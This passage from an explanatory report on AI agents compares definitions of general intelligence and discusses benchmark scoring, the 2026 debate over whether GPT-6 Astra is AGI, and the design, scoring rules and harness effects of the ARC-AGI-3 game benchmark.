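Larger models still showed the effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned before each answer, presumably because they then worked out each sum afresh and relied less on the pattern of their previous answers. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models without reasoning failed after a handful.

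These models date from 2025. Developers have since built reasoning into nearly all the leading models, so self-conditioning in this form is probably a smaller problem now. The adding task is also very artificial. In more realistic tasks, an error that the model notices can even help, as the wrong guess about a late payment did in the invoice run. But if the model had misread a payment of €3,855 as €3,900 without noticing, the wrong figure would have stayed in the context looking like any other fact, and even careful reasoning from it would have led to a wrong result.

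A developer can reduce this risk by having the harness pass on only results that it has checked. If a separate agent reconciles each month and a script confirms that the causes the agent found add up to the difference, the next month's agent can start with a short, reliable summary and none of the failed attempts. The script exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the agent can repair a larger share of them. It won't catch two mistakes that cancel out.

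### Partial credit

An agent can complete parts of a long task correctly before it fails, and benchmark scores differ in whether they give credit for those parts. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate ordinary computer software. In its introductory paper, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, but this includes credit for partly completed tasks. The two scores come from different models and different measures, so the 52-point difference is not a gain. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% in the same OpenAI test. OpenAI estimates that Astra also took less time, roughly 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol.

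An agent's score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks earns 90% of the available credit on average, but it passes all ten in only 35% of runs. If the first failure ends the run, the agent earns about 59% of the credit on average and still passes all ten checks in 35% of runs. Average credit doesn't determine the completion rate. An average of 72.6% could come from an agent that finishes 72.6% of its tasks and achieves nothing on the others, or from one that gets most of the way through every task and never finishes any.

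Partial credit is a reasonable measure when a person can take over where the agent stopped. If the agent had explained the €2,100 double bill and missed the €45 bank charge, it would have accounted for 98% of the difference, and the bookkeeper could have found the rest in a few minutes. But if the agent had reported that the books balanced, she would have had no reason to look.

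## What general intelligence means, and why autonomy is not the same thing

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, mostly in software. They don't measure how many other kinds of work the agent could do, or how quickly it would learn a new kind. People who call a system generally intelligent usually mean that it can do many kinds of work, learn new kinds quickly, or both, but they have never agreed on the details.

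The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but few people noticed. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed the same phrase a few years later to researchers who needed a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese column on whether OpenAI's Astra model qualifies as AGI. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters artificial intelligence, and the group wanted a name for the field's original aim, a machine with the full range of human intelligence.

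### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into mathematics. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so the environment determines the goal. Their measure of an agent π is:

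```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)      (sum over all environments μ in E)
```

- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it.
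- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the one to prefer.

Suppose only three environments existed: betting on a biased coin, a small maze and chess, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores about 0.000001. A program that earns half the reward from the coin and the maze but loses every game of chess scores 0.078, about 80,000 times as much.

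Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as less intelligent than a very basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Under this definition, a higher score means more intelligence, but no particular score amounts to AGI. No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate an agent's score. The formula also ignores how much computation the agent uses. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, a critical history of the leading AI products, value its precision but object that it leaves out limits on resources and the conditions in which a real system would have to work.

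### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to treating skill as a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn other things too. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it skill at almost any task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, owed its skill to the intelligence of the people who programmed it.

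Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to allow for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to reconcile 95% of the studio's accounts correctly, but one practised on ten million sets of accounts and the other on only twenty sets. They are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and it is the better choice if the studio changes its accounting system.

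Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. An image classifier that recognises new photographs of cats generalises locally. A car that can drive anywhere without human help, or a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, generalises broadly, because it handles situations its makers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in the abstract. In 2019, the only examples Chollet knew of were living things. He uses the word "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the tasks people face.

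On this view, AGI would be a system that turns experience into skill about as efficiently as people do, across roughly the same range of tasks. To test for it, researchers need tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. The tasks must also assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark this way, and ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to it.

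His definition is awkward to apply to language models. He separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, such as a trained game-playing network. A language model with fixed weights looks like a skill program too. But when the invoice agent wrote a script to pair invoices with payments, it was producing a skill program for a task it had just been given. It is hard to judge how efficiently it did so, because the model's training data covers much of the internet and may include hundreds of similar scripts.

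### Performance and generality as separate scales

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which replaces a single threshold for AGI with two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

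The two lowest levels of the performance scale are "no AI" and "emerging". Above them, a competent system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system at least the 90th, and a virtuoso system at least the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each label can apply to a narrow system or a general one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and reports that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scale.

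Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how people and the system work together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging AGI claims, points out that autonomy is therefore not a condition for any level of AGI. A system that answered every question like an expert but never acted on its own could still be Expert AGI.

The weak point is the generality scale, which has only two values, narrow and general. A driverless car is less narrow than a Go program but far from general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead, while *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two. Even with more categories, researchers still have to decide which tasks to count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),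 which builds on the DeepMind levels, proposes a list of human cognitive abilities for that purpose, arguing that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition or compare systems properly with people.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. An expert question-answering system that would qualify as AGI under *Levels of AGI* does not meet the charter's definition.

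The charter doesn't require the system to learn anything new. A company could meet the definition by training a system on each of a thousand occupations in turn, at enormous cost, even if the system could not then learn another. Chollet would credit that achievement to the company, though the distinction might not matter to an employer who needed only those thousand jobs done.

Fletcher and Khan compare the charter with other companies' definitions. Google's requires a system to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, with no mention of money or autonomy. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising that it is an AI. By his definition, transformative AI arrives when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money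 involved. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on prices and competitors as well as the product, but the threshold made sense in a contract that limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had achieved AGI.

None of these definitions specifies which humans to compare the system with. Most people can't draft a contract or wire a house, so a system could outperform the average person at nearly every job and still be worse at each than the people who do it for a living.

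### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, answer that question by choosing a particular kind of person. In October 2025 they defined AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The tests use adapted versions of tasks that psychologists give to people, and each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points:

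| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

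These results are from 2025, and both models are now out of date. The differences between scores on individual abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, a combination that hardly ever occurs in people.

The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts how many jobs a system could take over. The definition also leaves out autonomy. It includes planning as a part of reasoning, but a chatbot that planned well and left every action to its user could in principle score 100%.

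### What an average hides

A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for the tenth gets 90% from Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is misleading, because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses that would cripple the whole system. He considers a family of averages:

```
M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)
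```

*s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100. With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. A single zero makes that product zero, so the system with nine perfect scores falls from 90% to 0%. GPT-5, which also has a zero score, falls from 57% to 0%.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. He replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down, and the result depends heavily on which number he uses. A number a million times smaller would have given GPT-5 about 4%. His preferred measure averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

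The geometric mean depends too heavily on scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 10 out of 100, its arithmetic mean would rise by one point, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49%. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she had no general intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses cripple a system, but a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't distinguish those weaknesses from ones the system can work around.

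Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a slow system can still learn and reason if it has time, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He suggests weighting abilities by how central they are to intelligence, partly on the evidence of human test results. But his illustrative weights give reasoning 14% and memory storage only 7%. Applied to the 2025 scores, they would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%, so they make the missing memory count for less. His other proposal addresses the problem better. It is to test a system, close the session and test it again after a delay, to find out whether it has kept the ability or only had the material in front of it.

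### Whether people are general

Most of these definitions use humans as the standard for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists who can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and dealing with one another because survival depended on it. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. When Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, made this argument publicly before the paper, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that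 real people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Chollet had already conceded most of this. He notes that people navigate well in two dimensions, worse in three and not at all in four, and he calls human intelligence general "only in a limited sense". He keeps it as the standard because human tasks are the only range researchers know how to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. Their objection is partly to the word "general", and a definition that states its range plainly can answer that part. Their stronger argument against using people as the target is that people do badly at some of the most useful tasks for AI, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

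They propose a different aim, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, so they wouldn't have to test it on an endless list of tasks.

Speed of adaptation measures how quickly a system can learn a new task, which the charter and the ten abilities mostly miss. If the studio switched to new accounting software, the bookkeeper would want to know how soon the agent could use it. But an agent that learns it quickly may have had the manual in its training data. Unlike speed alone, Chollet's measure allows for prior knowledge. The result also depends on which tasks a tester chooses, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Their target is harder to reach than most versions of AGI,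 since it requires a system to be able to surpass people at everything they do.

### Four systems on two axes

Autonomy and generality are easier to tell apart in familiar machines. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | High. It can run for years after somebody sets the temperature. | Almost none. It responds to one reading by switching the heating on or off. |
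| Driverless taxi | High. The passenger names a destination and the car makes the driving decisions. | Limited. It has to cope with events on the road that nobody foresaw, but it can only drive. |
| Chatbot without tools | Low. It does nothing between messages, and the user carries out every step. | High. It can discuss a lease, a recipe and a proof in one afternoon. |
| Coding agent | Medium to high, depending on its permissions. | High but uneven. It works best where a test can check the result. |

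Performance is also distinct from generality. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

A machine can be autonomous without being general if its surroundings are predictable enough. A thermostat needs no supervision because a cold room always requires the same response. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores autonomy and generality separately, so it puts scripted office software on its lowest level, even though such software scores at least 0.95 out of 1 for autonomy on its own scripts. The software fails if the task changes even slightly.

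A general system isn't necessarily autonomous either, because a developer decides what it may do. The chatbot and the coding agent may run on the same model, yet only the agent acts between messages. The August change to Claude Code's default gave the tool more autonomy without making its models better at learning. If the studio required approval for every step, its agent would be far less autonomous but just as general.

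### Where autonomy and generality meet

Autonomy and generality are separate in principle, but a system in an open environment needs some generality to make use of its autonomy. Suppose the bookkeeper leaves the invoice agent to run the accounts for a year. A customer may go bankrupt, the bank may change the format of its statements, and a designer may start accepting goods as payment. Nobody can write instructions for all of this in advance. When its instructions don't cover a situation, the agent has to ask her, stop, or work out what to do from what it knows about the studio and about business in general. The more often it can work out a good response itself, the longer she can sensibly leave it alone. Chollet uses "autonomy" for this overlap when he writes of systems that handle situations their creators did not plan for.

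An agent can also act incompetently when its instructions don't cover a situation. It may apply the nearest familiar rule and record the posters as an unpaid debt. The agent is equally autonomous whether it handles the situation well or badly, so a long unsupervised run is evidence of generality only if the agent met something unfamiliar and dealt with it properly.

None of the main definitions of general intelligence requires a system to choose its own goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal comes from the environment through the reward, and Chollet does not try to model why a system pursues a goal. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could include setting goals, but on Business Standard's reading it only means doing the work without step-by-step direction. Choosing goals is not enough to show general intelligence, since a trivial program could pick them at random from a list.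 But choosing them well requires broad knowledge. An agent that decided unprompted to look into why the studio keeps billing customers twice would have to know enough about how businesses work to understand what the studio is trying to do.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a guiding idea for the company's mission. OpenAI did not claim AGI in its launch materials. Jensen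 Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

Neither man named a definition or a test. For Brockman, the charter is the obvious candidate, and Astra has moved closest to its autonomy requirement. Business Standard considers it more autonomous than any earlier OpenAI model. But the charter also requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. These scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people without human results on the same tasks, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of the economy. Huang's claim is even harder to assess because, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes, he offered no definition or further evidence.

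The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate. He accepts that Astra has advanced in areas such as programming, but holds that it doesn't meet conventional definitions of AGI and that good benchmark results don't establish general ability. In 2022 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". This definition emphasizes reliability, which the charter and Chollet's definition don't mention. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

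In his reply to Huang, he cited a test that he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and the two men would take success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The pass mark is a compromise on the problem of averages, since a system may fail two tasks completely but can't make up for a third failure by excelling at the others. However, the test measures breadth of achievement, so it doesn't directly show how much training a system needed for each task.

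The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, including the Marcus-Brundage tasks. The society, which organises research conferences on AGI, concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions and none on others. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

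Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 in one of the benchmark's two test set-ups. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. But the foundation declined to treat the result as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. This judgment is based on Chollet's definition of general intelligence. Learning new games quickly is necessary under that definition, but people acquire skills over a much wider range of tasks.

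The launch changed little under other researchers' definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a user could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. His standard requires breadth but no minimum level of performance, and is close to what Morris and colleagues call "Emerging AGI". Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, says today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would have read far less than a person and learned much better. His standard, like Chollet's, is efficiency of learning, but it is stricter.

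Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because Agüera y Arcas counts the range of tasks a system can attempt, while Bach considers how little it needs in order to learn them. Disagreement like this could continue even after AGI arrives. Huxiu's column argues instead that a real arrival would end the argument, and so treats the amount of disagreement as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived.

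The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests ten abilities, may be the easiest of these to apply to Astra because it specifies the tasks and anyone can check the answers by hand. Earlier models' scores can't replace testing Astra itself, since GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 after about two years. But if Astra still scored zero for storing what it learns, it could reach at most 90%, and the definition requires 100% for AGI.

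## Adapting to unfamiliar situations: what ARC-AGI-3 measures

An agent can do well on a task, as the invoice agent did, because its training contained something very similar. A large model has too much training data for anyone to rule this out by reading it. Chollet's remedy is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, but such tasks are hard to keep new.

### How a test of novelty wears out

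ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Language models did badly until reasoning models appeared in late 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

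The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that better reasoning explains all of this. Its paper introducing the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a shortcut. A developer has a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, keeps the solutions that a program can confirm, and trains the model on the reasoning behind them. Enough repetitions produce millions of puzzles. The secret puzzles used for official scoring are still new to the model, but each one is now similar to something it has practised.

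The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use 3 as the code for green. The model's training data must have included ARC data, but the output doesn't show how much of its score depended on it.

A much smaller model shows how much practice on one kind of puzzle can achieve. In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* presented a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, most of the credit for the 76% belongs to the people who designed the model around the puzzles.

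### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The model's prompt reads "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains how to send a move, but the model has to work out what counts as winning.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the agent receives the current picture and makes one move. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes while the agent is thinking, so quick reflexes don't help.

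In one public game, ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object, changing the symbol on the way until the two match. The game draws on all four of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

- Exploration: the player presses keys to find out what moves and what alters the symbol.
- Modelling: from the results, the player works out rules that predict what the next move will do.
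- Goal-setting: nobody has mentioned matching symbols, so the player has to guess that this is the aim.
- Planning and execution: the player chooses a route, and changes it if a prediction turns out to be wrong.

The designers assumed players had only the seemingly inborn knowledge that Chollet allows in such tests, so they left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

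ARC Prize also had to make sure that the games differed from one another. It checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, in which case the games probably shared too much. It also checked how often random play could complete a level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a 2025 trial with early versions of the games, in which the winning program learned which moves changed the screen and otherwise tried moves largely at random. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 moves. For the final games, ARC Prize set a threshold for random play of one success in 10,000 attempts at a level.

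Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition whose entrants never see them. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public set helps developers less. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prizewinner in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to his program's official score.

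### What "humans score 100%" means

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no training or instructions, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% therefore means that some people beat every game, not that a typical person would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the scoring rules for AI. The estimate comes from a company whose models were doing badly at the time, but it is plausible because people lose marks under those rules for unfinished levels and wasted moves.

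### Scoring

The score depends on how many moves the agent needs in a game that it has never played before. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and ranks them by their number of moves. The middle person sets the human baseline *h* (with an even number, the slower of the middle two). If the agent needs *a* moves, its score for the level is:

```
S = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²
```

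An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the baseline to save money. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Later levels carry more weight, because they require the player to have understood the game. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent completes three of the five:

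| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3, so the agent scores 3/15, or 20%, for the game. A second limit is the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%. The game score can't exceed this, however few moves the agent used. The overall result is the average score across all games.

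Speed on some levels can make up for waste on others. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can earn up to 1.32 times its weight. An agent that reached the cap on the first four levels and took twice the baseline on the fifth would score 96.5% for the game. An agent can therefore score near 100% without matching people on every level.

The formula counts only moves, so an agent can write thousands of words of reasoning before making one without lowering its score. ARC Prize deliberately uses the number of moves as a proxy for time, data, computing and risk. This is a suitable way to measure how much experience an agent needs to learn something new, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. However, it leaves out the cost of the reasoning, which matters to a customer who pays for every token.

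### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize launched the test in March, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the highest score at the time, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those scores used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten testers, and gave no bonus for beating it. ARC Prize changed both rules in April, which put Opus 4.6 in front with 0.50%. An agent would score about the same by completing only the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed.

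| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the private games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, using features the model's developer designed.

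The test conditions changed slightly over time. In a reposted thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward, and said it would not retest earlier models because of the cost. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with that prompt, so the new wording can't explain much of the later rise in scores.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation admits that one of its own predictions failed. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even on games they could solve. But once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra went further. At its highest effort setting and with the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. (That run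 scored 98.6%. The 99.9% came from a lower effort setting.)

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded each game's rules in its own compact notation, along with the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the sequence of changes it planned. In one game it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated parts of games into algebra, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported.

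Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. It gives one figure per model, and scores this high presumably come from the Provider Adapter harness.

Some other models remain close to zero. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. These models solve most puzzles when they are given all the examples at the start, but they still can't work out the rules of a game by playing it. The scores alone don't show whether the older puzzles had become too familiar or exploring is a separate and harder skill.

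### Whose adaptability?

A harness, like a detailed prompt, can supply a strategy that a person worked out. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using only three public games, then ran them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that lets the model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

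ARC Prize concludes that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to games its designers haven't seen. The two results don't fit this conclusion perfectly, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names as the researchers' targets. The harness therefore seems to have worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Such uneven transfer would still be a poor basis for a claim to general intelligence. The TR87 result also rules out the explanation that early scores were low because Opus 4.6 couldn't read the grid or send moves. With the harness, it played almost as efficiently as people.

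A harness can also hold a model back. In July OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from only a list of past moves and short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its weights, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

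Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report both the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less fair.

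His distinction is sensible. A setting that summarises long conversations would help the invoice agent as much as a game-playing one. By contrast, the second-placed program in the June competition has a built-in rule that makes some of its exploratory clicks favour small shapes in rare colours, because these tend to be buttons. That rule encodes human knowledge about the games and would not help the invoice agent.

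ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its effort setting, while under the Provider Adapter it never scored below 96.7%. The Standard score is the fairer comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter score seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, whereas the Standard harness discards the model's earlier thinking on every turn.

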